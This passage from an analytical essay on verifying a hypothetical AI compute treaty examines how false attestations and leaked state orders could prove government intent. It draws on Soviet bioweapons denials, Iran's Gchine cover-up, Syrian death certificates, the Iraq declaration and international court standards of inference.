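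His organisation exists to collect documents of this kind, so he has an interest in presenting them as important. Still, the record of the International Criminal Court shows how often prosecutors fail in cases against senior people. Of 17 cases that went through the pre-trial stage by 2015, judges refused to confirm any charge in four, and prosecutors withdrew two more for lack of evidence. Brown and Wiley add the case against Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, which collapsed in January 2019. Wiley attributes much of this to the court's difficulty in working in dangerous places.

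Under an AI treaty, the gap could be wider, because hundreds of people may know about a training run while it takes only one meeting to decide to hide it.

### An American rule that requires a written order

A state can require its own officials to put secret instructions in writing. The United States has done so since 1977 through Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added the section as an exception to a new rule that listed companies keep accurate books, because companies doing secret work for the government might otherwise have had to describe that work in their accounts.

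Paragraph (2) of the section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires companies to keep books that fairly reflect their transactions and to maintain internal accounting controls. Paragraph (3) exempts a person from those duties, and from any liability for breaching them, when that person cooperates with the head of a federal agency on a national security matter. The person must have acted on the agency head's "specific, written directive", issued under presidential authority. The directive must set out the facts that justify it, and it lapses after a year unless renewed in writing. The agency head must keep a complete file of directives and, every 1 October, send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the matters the directives covered. In 2006 President George W. Bush delegated his role under the provision to the Director of National Intelligence.

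A company that wants this protection therefore needs the order in writing, since an oral request from an official protects nobody. The agency cannot lawfully throw its copy away, and members of another branch of government learn that something happened.

The exception removes only the duties in paragraph (2). Paragraph (5) still forbids anyone to knowingly falsify the same books. The exception does not mention the certifications that chief executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it does not authorise anyone to lie to a treaty body. A company with a valid directive may leave a secret contract out of its accounts, but the directive does not permit it to tell foreign inspectors that the contract does not exist.

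The rule would give a foreign verifier little direct evidence, because the file stays inside the agency and the committees keep their summaries secret. A government that had decided to break a treaty could also ignore its own filing rules. The rule does show that a major power has accepted a duty to document its secret instructions to companies, and has kept that duty in law for almost fifty years. A treaty could call for each party to adopt something similar, such as a domestic law that voids any promise of immunity to a signer unless a minister has put it in writing. Signers would then have a reason to insist on a written promise. The law would need careful drafting, because honouring written promises to people who lie comes close to authorising the lie.

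### Sverdlovsk and the talking points

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A military biological facility called Compound 19 stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons.

Evidence of the accident accumulated fairly quickly. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepts from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes, which later showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that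 Russian and American researchers spent two years interviewing survivors and studying public health records. They concluded that spores from a military facility had caused the outbreak, which killed 68 people. None of this evidence could show who in Moscow had decided to blame the outbreak on meat.

Meanwhile the Soviet government made more false statements. From 1987 it filed declarations under the convention's new system for exchanging information but left out its offensive programme, much of which ran through Biopreparat, a huge research organisation with a civilian cover story. In 1988 Soviet health officials travelled to the United States and presented the meat story to American scientists.

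After Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in October 1989 and started to describe the Soviet biological weapons system, Soviet officials recorded their decision to keep lying. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published translations of what they wrote to one another as they prepared for the questions that would follow. According to a draft memo of 19 December 1989, officials had decided in a high-level discussion to keep the story of natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West an investigation was under way. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that sharing information would contradict everything the country had said about never having biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew what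 he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest, and the Soviet official who received them took detailed notes. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about the biological weapons programme. On 27 and 30 July a group met in Zaikov's office to write talking points for Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze to use with US Secretary of State James Baker. Both the draft and the final version survive, and the final version includes the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

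These talking points are close to a compelled false attestation, except that the minister who delivered them knew about the concealment and had taken part in discussing it. They show a group of named officials preparing a specific falsehood for a specific listener. Zaikov's letter is harder to use as evidence. Hoffman judges it so selective that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. It proves what Gorbachev was told on one day in May, but an investigator would be wrong to treat it as a full account of what the leadership knew.

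The documents survived because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member who worked on arms control, kept his papers. His collection went to the Hoover Institution in California, whose *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists 20 boxes of memoranda, diaries and meeting notes. Hoffman first disclosed the biological weapons documents in a 2009 book, some 19 years after the talking points. Defectors revealed what they knew much sooner. Pasechnik talked within weeks of leaving, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, followed him in 1992. But Pasechnik could not have described the meetings in Zaikov's office, because they took place after his departure and partly in response to it.

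In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and Russia gave the United Nations a declaration about the old programme. The Spectator (1993) reported that officials claimed all offensive work had stopped on the day of Yeltsin's decree. It also reported that the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to Moscow in August 1992 to raise continuing concerns.

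The case supports the claim that a state will create written records when it has to answer a precise question. It also weakens the argument for attestations in particular, because diplomats prompted these records by asking questions, without any rule about signatures.

### Iran's uranium mine

Iran's false account of the Gchine mine shows what happens when a verifier asks for supporting documents as well as answers. The mine, near Bandar Abbas, was meant to supply uranium for the Amad Plan, Iran's secret nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. On 21 May 2004, Iran declared the mine to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a civilian project of the country's atomic energy organisation.

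Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Gchine Coverup Part 3*, reconstruct who approved that account. Iran's Supreme National Security Council, under Hassan Rouhani, ordered the mine's transfer from the defence ministry to the atomic energy organisation, whose head agreed. The transfer began on 18 March 2003. Officials had until 8 April 2004 to choose a company for the cover story. They chose Kimia Maadan, a contractor that had done early work on the site. Around September 2004 a general in the Revolutionary Guards warned the head of the Amad Plan, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, that inspectors would ask about Gchine. He ordered a "comprehensive scheme" and noted that a senior committee would have to approve it.

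Iran wanted to say that Kimia Maadan had worked for the civilian agency until June 2003, but the company had apparently dissolved in December 2001. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Gchine Coverup*, examined a company record on which somebody had written new dates in blue ink above the typed ones, changing the date of deregistration from 7 February 2002 to 8 June 2003. Iran gave the IAEA the June date, with a document to support it. In 2008 the IAEA accepted the explanation as consistent with the documents and with what it already knew.

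The marked-up record came to light because Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse in 2018 and took part of Iran's archive on its nuclear work. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that they took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials thought was about a fifth of the archive. Israel shared the collection with the IAEA and the United States, according to the Belfer Center, the Harvard institute that published the report. Iran had probably kept the papers to preserve the technical knowledge in them, and in doing so it also preserved evidence of its deception.

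Some of the archive shows officials studying the verifier. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reported that Iranians had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, annotated them and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites. Iran's foreign minister answered that "the Zionists are spreading a lot of lies" (The Algemeiner, *Israel Says Iran Stole Classified Docs From UN Atomic Agency*). An official who writes a false answer beside an inspector's question has made an unusually clear record of intent. But a state that knows the questions in advance can also prepare better answers, so a verifier has to guard its files.

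In 2019 the IAEA began asking about four other sites. Inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium, the IAEA (2025) reported in February. The fourth had already been extensively cleaned up. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had stored material or equipment from it at the other until 2018. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, complain that the agency used the archive too sparingly, mentioning Gchine, for example, only in passing.

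On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution that found Iran in breach of its obligations. According to the wording DW quoted, the board based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites. It did not base the finding on the decision in 2003 and 2004 to tell a false story about a mine. The old papers contributed indirectly, by helping inspectors ask questions that Iran then failed to answer credibly.

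### Syrian death certificates

Under President Bashar al-Assad, Syrian security services tortured and starved large numbers of detainees to death. Doctors in military hospitals signed thousands of routine death certificates that falsely gave natural causes, typically heart attack or respiratory failure.

The process came to light through a military police photographer known as Caesar, who fled in 2013 with about 53,000 images. Three former international prosecutors, Desmond de Silva, Geoffrey Nice and David Crane, questioned him for a report published in January 2014. He told them that his unit photographed each body with a number that identified the detainee and the security branch responsible. The hospital then added another number so that its records would falsely show that the detainee had died there. According to Caesar, the photographs let officials issue a death certificate without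 showing the family the body, and gave superiors proof that their subordinates had carried out execution orders.

The images the state used to support its lie also disproved it. The state could not easily do without them, because officials who ordered killings wanted proof that they had been carried out, and the clerks who prepared the certificates needed a way to match names to corpses.

More evidence has come out since Assad's government fell in December 2024. In February 2025 Caesar identified himself as Farid al-Mazhan and said that the orders to photograph the dead had come from the highest levels. In December 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and the German broadcaster NDR began publishing the *Damascus Dossier*, based on more than 134,000 files from Syrian intelligence agencies. The material includes death certificates from military hospitals and over 33,000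 photographs, most of them taken after Caesar had left. Officials kept photographing the dead for years after the world had seen what Caesar's photographs revealed.

A single death certificate with a false cause doesn't show who wanted the falsehood, since the doctor might have made a mistake or protected a colleague. When many doctors in several hospitals attribute the deaths of emaciated and injured prisoners to the same few causes, a common policy becomes by far the best explanation. That reasoning would be harder to apply to an AI treaty, which might produce a few dozen attestations a year, of which only a handful would be false.

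### Spoken orders, burned files and forged letters

The three cases are a biased sample because somebody kept the papers in each. States that gave their orders orally and burned any written records are harder to study.

Historians have never found a written order from Hitler to exterminate the Jews, and many doubt that he signed one. But the officials under him still needed written records to coordinate. After the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where senior officials discussed how their agencies would cooperate in the genocide, Adolf Eichmann's office produced 30 copies of the minutes. Only one has been found, in the files of the foreign ministry. A leader can give his own orders orally more easily than he can run an operation across several ministries without correspondence. But a false attestation may involve only one ministry and one firm, and could be arranged in two conversations.

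South Africa shows how thoroughly a state can destroy its records. Its government secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Before President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, officials had shredded its records, reportedly some 12,000 documents. IAEA inspectors could still check how much weapons material the country had made, because the enrichment plant's operating records survived. The shredding did the most damage to design files and policy papers. If a state did the same after an AI violation, a verifier might be able to estimate the size of a training run but not learn who approved it.

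Destroying records creates problems for a state that is still lying. It loses the script its witnesses have to follow, and whoever shreds the papers becomes another witness. Both problems were smaller for South Africa because it destroyed its papers as it was giving up the programme.

Forged records could lead a verifier to blame a state for an order it never gave. In 2002 an Italian journalist gave American officials letters purporting to show that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium a year. The IAEA received copies in February 2003 and quickly rejected them. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, cited the constitution of 1965 instead of the one then in force. The agency's director reported the forgery to the Security Council on 7 March, but the United States had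 already used the uranium story in its public case for a war that began two weeks later.

### Telling a real order from a fake

Guidance from the Council of Europe lists ways to support a document's authenticity: technical analysis, context and related documents, other physical or digital evidence, and testimony. Investigators in the three cases used different combinations of these.

The Katayev papers have a known owner and a known route from his desk to a public archive. Outsiders can also check them against events the Soviet side did not control. The two ambassadors knew what they had said on 14 May 1990, and Baker had heard the talking points. Shevardnadze alluded in his memoirs to "an unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty.

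Thieves working for a hostile government supplied the Iranian papers, which is a reason to doubt them. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called the evidence forged and fabricated, and blamed sabotage for uranium particles at two of the sites. But rejecting all evidence from intelligence sources would exclude too much. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors depend heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities. The journalist Gareth Porter made a more careful objection to an earlier set of documents on Iran. He argued that the IAEA had required Iran to prove them false, when it should have required their suppliers to prove them genuine.

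Albright and Burkhard's work on the company record meets that standard better than most. Each Iranian company announcement carries a serial number, and Kimia Maadan's was 32/40479. They found the preceding number, 32/40478, in an official database on an announcement dated 7 February 2002, the typed date. Two announcements from 8 June 2003, the handwritten date, had the numbers 32/9117 and 32/9148. Kimia Maadan's number therefore fits the typed date rather than the handwritten one. They do not claim certainty, because they never saw the version that Iran gave the IAEA and could not find the company's own announcement in the database.

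Outside experts have had only limited access to the archive as a whole. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* notes that two members of the Harvard team that inspected samples in Israel acknowledged the limits of their visit. The uranium particles independently support the papers, though they can have other explanations. The IAEA at one stage called it "possible" that a foreign mining operation had contaminated one site, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

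Caesar's photographs also needed corroboration, particularly because Qatar, which backed Assad's opponents, had paid for the prosecutors' report. Forensic specialists examined several thousand images for signs of manipulation and injury. For *If the Dead Could Speak* (2015), Human Rights Watch researchers matched the courtyard in some photographs to satellite images of a military hospital in Damascus, and verified the cases of 27 victims through relatives and friends. Many of the death certificates are genuine hospital documents with false contents. Authentication can establish that the hospital issued the certificate, and the photograph of the body can show that the stated cause was a lie. Investigators also have to establish who has handled the files that people carried out of abandoned offices after December 2024.

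Generative AI weakens these checks. A language model would be unlikely to name a foreign minister who had been out of office for 11 years, and it could produce hundreds of consistent memos in an official's style at almost no cost. Errors like those that exposed the Niger letters will become rarer, so their absence will be weaker evidence that a document is authentic. Public databases also offer less protection than they did, because a forger could look up the right range of serial numbers just as Albright and Burkhard did.

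Comparing a leaked document with information that a forger cannot see should be more reliable. A verifier can keep its interview notes secret and test whether a leaked cover story answers the questions that inspectors asked. Many email servers sign outgoing messages with a secret key, so a leaked ministry email may carry proof of its origin. This check fails if the key has leaked or if the official used a private chat application that leaves no such signature.

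Generative AI also helps a guilty state deny genuine evidence. Iran called its documents fabricated without needing to mention AI, and a government caught in 2027 could say the same about a real recording of its minister with a much better chance of being believed. Verifiers also benefit, because the same models can search 55,000 pages for contradictions that a small team of translators would miss. On balance, generative AI probably weakens the argument for attestations, which depends on a leaked document persuading people who would rather not believe it.

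### What the form should ask for

Treaty drafters can design the attestation form so that a false answer requires more supporting lies and leaves more of them outside the state's control, though they cannot dictate what a cheating ministry writes down.

The verifier should store the signed original outside the signer's country, with a record of when and how it arrived. On the day the attestation is filed, the firm should also deposit a cryptographic hash of the logs and spreadsheets behind it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, so the firm keeps its trade secrets. If a whistleblower later hands over a spreadsheet, the verifier can check whether that exact file existed on the filing date. A firm could still deposit the hash of a false spreadsheet, but it could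 not later swap in a better one, as Iran apparently did with its company record. Hashes would not help with a ministry's secret memo, because nobody would deposit a hash of it.

Every factual claim should have a named source. A signer who states that the largest training run used 8 × 10²³ FLOP would name the employee who supplied the figure and the log it came from. This follows from the Gchine case, in which a request for supporting evidence led officials to alter a document and keep the marked-up copy. Naming sources also helps when the state has kept the signer ignorant, because the verifier then knows whom to interview. But the security services could use the list of names to decide whom to watch. Firms could file the names under seal, and the verifier would open them only during an investigation, though the state could probably still get the list from the firm.

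The form should also try to establish who instructed the signer by asking for facts that other people can check. The signer would list every contact in the previous 90 days with a government official about the attestation or the activities it covers, with names, dates and places, and would attach any written instruction or promise of protection. Asking directly whether an official told the signer what to write is riskier, because an officer acting under orders will answer no, and the state can later use that answer to support a rogue-actor account. Some contacts will be innocent, since regulators routinely talk to companies. But if a signer leaves out a meeting that appears in a visitor log or a phone's location history, the verifier has caught a lie about the state's involvement without having to prove anything about chips.

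Finally, the verifier could let signers deposit documents. At the yearly interview in a third country, each signer would be alone with a sealed box and could put in it a copy of an assurance, a note of a conversation or nothing. The verifier would open the box only with the signer's consent, or if the signer died, disappeared or went on trial for the attestation. Every signer would go through the same procedure, so the state could not tell who had left something. A ministry that wanted to blame a signer would have to consider that the box might contain evidence against the ministry.

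## What a false attestation proves about the state's intent

A false signature on its own proves very little about the state's intent. An authenticated order to sign is much stronger evidence, which is why papers in a signer's sealed box would matter. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much stronger the order is.

### The odds that the state directed the violation

Suppose a verifier has proved that a firm exceeded the cap on training runs, and believes that governments direct about one in five such violations. The odds of state direction are then 1 to 4. For each new piece of evidence, the verifier multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the state directed the violation divided by the probability of seeing it if the firm acted alone. All the figures here are illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate them.

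The officers attest falsely with probability 0.95 if the state directed the violation and 0.90 if the firm acted alone. The second figure is high because a cheating firm can hardly file a true statement, and filing nothing would itself break the treaty. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a false attestation raises the probability that the state directed the violation from 20% to 21%.

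Now suppose that an authenticated order from the state would surface with probability 0.10 if the state directed the violation and 0.001 if it did not. The second probability is above zero because a good enough forgery could pass every check. The likelihood ratio is 100, so finding such an order raises the probability of state direction from 20% to 96%.

The attestation rule gives the verifier more chances to find such an order. Suppose the chance of one surfacing is 0.05 without the rule, because somebody might still leak the instruction to carry out the run, and 0.10 with it. The table applies these figures to 1,000 proven violations, of which the state directed 200.

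| What the verifier has | State directed it (200 cases) | Firm acted alone (800 cases) | Chance that the state directed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false attestation | 190 | 720 | 21% |
| An authenticated order, no attestation rule | 10 | 0.8 | 93% |
| An authenticated order, attestation rule | 20 | 0.8 | 96% |
| No order, attestation rule | 180 | 799.2 | 18% |

On these assumptions, the rule exposes ten more of the 200 state-directed violations. It does little to make any single order more convincing, and it might not do even that, because it also creates a new kind of document to forge. The other 180 cases produce no order.

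Finding no order therefore lowers the chance of state direction only from 20% to 18%, so a verifier who took it as clearing the government would be wrong nearly one time in five. It is stronger evidence when the search would probably have found an order if one existed. If an order surfaced in 80% of state-directed cases, finding none would cut the chance to about 5%.

The 0.10 probability that a genuine order would surface may well be too high. At the highest of Grimes's three leak rates, twelve people had only a 1.5% chance of revealing a secret within five years. Using 0.015 instead lowers the likelihood ratio from 100 to 15, and a verifier who sees an authenticated order should then be 79% confident that the state ordered the lie, rather than 96%. Fewer genuine orders would surface while convincing forgeries stayed as common, so a larger share of the orders that surfaced would be fakes.

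The figure of 0.001 also leaves out cases where the order is genuine but the state never directed the run. A government may discover a firm's violation afterward and order the officers to lie about it, to avoid embarrassment or to keep the model. If governments do this in one in ten of the cases where a firm acts alone, and these orders come to light as often as any others, the likelihood ratio falls to about nine and the chance that the state directed the run falls to 70%.

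An order to lie is better evidence that the state hid a violation than that it planned one. Either is enough to show state intent, and dates can often distinguish the two. If a ministry drafted the false wording three weeks before the training run began, it knew about the run in advance.

### When a lie shows knowledge of guilt

Criminal courts have long used lies to infer what the liar knew. A suspect who invents an alibi seems to know that the truth would be damaging, and American lawyers call such a lie evidence of "consciousness of guilt".

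In *R v Lucas* (1981), the English Court of Appeal set out when a lie can support other evidence against a defendant. The lie must be deliberate and about something that matters to the case, and the defendant must have told it because he or she realised the truth would show guilt. Evidence other than the disputed testimony it is meant to support must prove that it was a lie. The court noted that people also lie to strengthen a true defence, out of shame, or to hide disgraceful behaviour from their families. English judges still warn juries about such motives.

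Requiring independent proof prevents circular reasoning. If a verifier calls an attestation false because it suspects a secret data centre, it cannot then cite the false attestation as evidence that the data centre exists. Other evidence, such as power consumption or chip records, has to show that the statement was untrue.

Courts draw similar inferences about organisations. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a company said it had dismissed a 57-year-old supervisor for poor record-keeping, and he produced evidence that his records were in order. The United States Supreme Court held that a jury that disbelieved an employer's explanation could infer that the employer was covering up discrimination. The jury did not have to draw that inference, and the court noted that doing so would be unreasonable if the record clearly revealed some other, lawful reason for the dismissal. An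 employer may, for example, lie to hide a reason that is lawful but embarrassing.

When an officer signs falsely under orders, her lie fails the *Lucas* test on motive. She may fear losing her passport or going to prison, or believe that loyalty to her country requires the lie. Her signature is better evidence of her fear than of her conduct. If she had no part in the training run, she may have no guilt of her own to hide.

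When an officer lies under orders, the false attestation is evidence about the person who gave the order. An official who tells an officer to write "8 × 10²³" when the true figure is 3 × 10²⁴ must have known, or at least suspected, that the true figure was a problem. Nobody was threatening the official, so fear of a superior does not explain the choice. But if the official was passing on somebody else's instruction, the same reasoning applies one step higher, and the verifier has to follow the chain until it reaches a person who was free to decide. Whether that person's decision counts as the state's is a matter of attribution.

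A state that orders officers to sign a false attestation may be hiding something other than a forbidden training run. Suppose a ministry orders a firm to leave a data centre off its declaration because the military uses it to break codes, and the firm's officers sign the false statement. No training run there comes anywhere near the cap. The state has deliberately broken its duty to declare the site, but anyone who concludes that it trained a forbidden model is wrong.

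### What international courts infer about states

International courts cannot search a ministry, so they have had to decide how much they may infer from evidence outside it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, addressed this question in its first case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines, and Britain could not prove who had laid them.

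In its 1949 judgment, the court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters. But exclusive control meant that Britain could not collect direct evidence there, so the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The court gave such evidence special weight when linked facts led logically to a single conclusion, and required that it leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. Although the court never established who laid them, it concluded that Albania must have known of the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the ships.

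A verifier is in much the same position as Britain was. It cannot enter the ministry, but it may be able to show that a run of a given size needed an electricity allocation, an export licence and a security clearance that only the government could grant. From these facts, a court could find, without seeing any order, that the state knew about the run. An attestation would add little to such a case.

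The court was less willing to draw conclusions from missing papers. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no inference against it. In the Bosnian genocide case, decided in 2007, Serbia supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the court to demand the full text. The court declined because Bosnia had plenty of other material, it said, and remarked only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court could draw its own conclusions. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, objected in his dissent. If treaty drafters want withheld records to count against a state, they should include an explicit provision.

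In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that statements by senior political figures have particular value as evidence when they acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state, because they are then a kind of admission. By that standard, an attestation of compliance is weak proof of compliance, because the state wants others to believe it. A minister's written promise to protect a signer "if the filing is challenged" would carry a great deal of weight. The court also warned that many press reports of a fact may all come from one source. Ten newspaper reports of the same leaked order therefore count as only one piece of evidence.

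### Intent as the only reasonable inference

The strictest rules on inferring intent come from genocide cases, in which the court must find that a state's forces meant to destroy a group, in whole or in part. In the Bosnian case, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for such exceptionally grave charges and held that a pattern of conduct could prove the intent only if it pointed to nothing else. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the court clarified that genocidal intent must be the only inference that could reasonably be drawn from the acts.

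Few claims passed this test. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) explains that the evidence in the Bosnian case met the standard only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and that none of the evidence in the Croatian case met it. In the Croatian case, the court accepted that Serb forces had killed and abused many Croats, but the purpose could have been to drive them out. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, May 2026) described the court's approach to evidence as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

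Six months later, on 19 November 2026, the court made such a finding, holding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Gambia had brought the case in 2019 over the army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It was the first time the court had ruled that a state had committed genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

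The court's reasoning is useful for anyone who has to test a government's excuse. Myanmar said its forces had been fighting insurgents who had attacked police and army posts. The court accepted that the attacks had happened. But *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, reports that the court found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) groups the factors behind the inference under four headings: the general context, the selective targeting of the Rohingya, acts that attacked the foundations of the group, and the systematic nature and scale of the conduct. The judgment sets out these factors before it considers whether other inferences could explain what Myanmar did.

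The six dissenters, who had looked at the same evidence as the majority, had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation, so genocide was not the only one. Klamberg (2026) notes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that all the judges agreed genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. For example, an army can intend to expel part of a group and destroy the rest. He argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

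A rogue-actor account calls for the same two checks. Suppose a government says that a firm exceeded the cap to beat a competitor. The firm's internal messages may well support this claim, and it may be true, but it does not rule out state direction, since the firm could also have been carrying out a ministry's order. The account helps the government only if it explains why the ministry approved the electricity supply and why the ministry's lawyer edited the attestation.

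Commentators disagree about how much the court has changed. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic finds that the court kept the high standard of proof and the strict rule of inference but weighed the evidence much more flexibly than before. He thinks the dissenters are partly right that the majority followed the old test in form but weakened it in practice, though he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

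By his account, the court was somewhat cautious about the findings of one UN investigation because the investigators had looked only for "reasonable grounds to believe". The court gave considerable weight to a second body, which had collected evidence to a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A verifier that expects its reports to end up before a court should decide early which standard it is applying, and state it.

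### Which standards would apply to an AI treaty

Martin points out that people debating how to prove genocide mix up three questions: how certain the court must be, what it may infer from circumstantial evidence, and whether intent requires purpose or only knowledge. The answers for an AI treaty differ from those for genocide.

Genocide requires the purpose of destroying a group, but exceeding a limit on computation would normally break a treaty whatever anyone intended. State intent would matter mainly for how seriously other countries took the breach. Proving it would require showing that officials knew of the violation and decided to commit it or hide it, but not that they had any further aim. This is close to what Britain had to prove about Albania, and much easier than what Gambia had to prove about Myanmar.

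The rule that intent must be the only reasonable inference arose because genocide requires a special purpose, and a treaty on AI need not adopt it. But the *Corfu Channel* test seems about as strict, since it requires facts that lead to a single conclusion and leave no room for reasonable doubt. The main advantage of a treaty case is that there is less to prove.

The "fully conclusive" standard is harder to set aside. The court requires more certainty for more serious charges, and in the second part of his EJIL: Talk! analysis Milanovic argues, against Judge Hilary Charlesworth's view, that the standard has never been confined to genocide. He thinks it would also cover war crimes and crimes against humanity. A state accused of secretly building a dangerous AI system would surely say that the charge was just as grave. Treaty drafters can avoid this argument by writing their own standard into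 the text, perhaps a lower one for ordering an inspection than for declaring a deliberate breach.

### False material as a wrong of its own

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with a state that denied an act and obstructed the investigation into it. In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russia denied any part in it for years, and investigators concluded that some of the material it had published or supplied was false.

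In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of flight MH17. It found that someone had fired the missile at the plane intentionally, most probably mistaking it for a military aircraft, but it did not need to decide who. Like the ICJ in 1949, the court can rely on inferences if they are strong, clear and consistent with one another, and it can consider how a state behaves when the court seeks evidence. But the case did not depend on Russia's falsehoods, because the international investigation had already traced the missile through wreckage, intercepted calls and images of the launcher.

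The court treated Russia's conduct after the crash mainly as further violations. Russia had failed to investigate the deaths properly or to cooperate with those who did, and its denials had added to the suffering of the victims' relatives. With this approach, a court can hold a state responsible for obstructing an investigation without making a risky inference from the obstruction to the original act. An AI treaty could similarly make ordering a false attestation a breach in itself. The verifier would then have to prove that the state ordered the attestation and that it was false, but not why the state gave the order.

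### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

The UN Security Council wrote a rule of this kind for Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. On 8 November 2002 it adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in material breach of those obligations and demanded a new declaration that was "currently accurate, full, and complete". Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" and cooperate fully would be a further material breach. The first "and" meant that a false statement or omission was not enough by itself.

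Iraq filed its declaration on 7 December. Eleven days later the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called it an "obvious falsehood" because it failed to account for stocks of chemical and nerve agents, according to PBS NewsHour's *Britain Accuses Iraq of "Obvious Falsehood" in Declaration* (2002). The next day Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said the omissions amounted to another material breach.

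Early in 2003 the White House listed the gaps in Iraq's weapons declaration and accused Iraq of choosing "to conceal and to lie". Earlier UN inspectors had concluded that Iraq had not accounted for enough growth medium to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax, for 1.5 tons of the nerve agent VX, or for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. The declaration still did not account for them. It also left out Iraq's supposed efforts to buy uranium abroad, but the letters describing a deal with Niger were forged, so Iraq could not have truthfully declared that deal.

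The governments had moved from saying that Iraq had not accounted for these weapons to saying that Iraq was hiding them. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, warned the Security Council against that step in February 2003. He said of some missing chemical agents that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not exclude the possibility.

The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterward, found no evidence that Saddam Hussein had possessed stocks of such weapons in 2003. It left open the possibility that a few remained, but not enough to matter militarily. Iraq had not fully complied, however. It had built 76 Al Samud II missiles, a type that had flown 183 km in tests, beyond the 150 km limit. The group also found clear evidence that Saddam meant to resume weapons work once sanctions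 ended.

Iraq had destroyed much of the unexplained material but could not prove it. In July 1991, after inspections turned out to be more thorough than expected, Saddam ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq did not document the destruction, so twelve years later it could not have accounted for those weapons properly even if it had wanted to.

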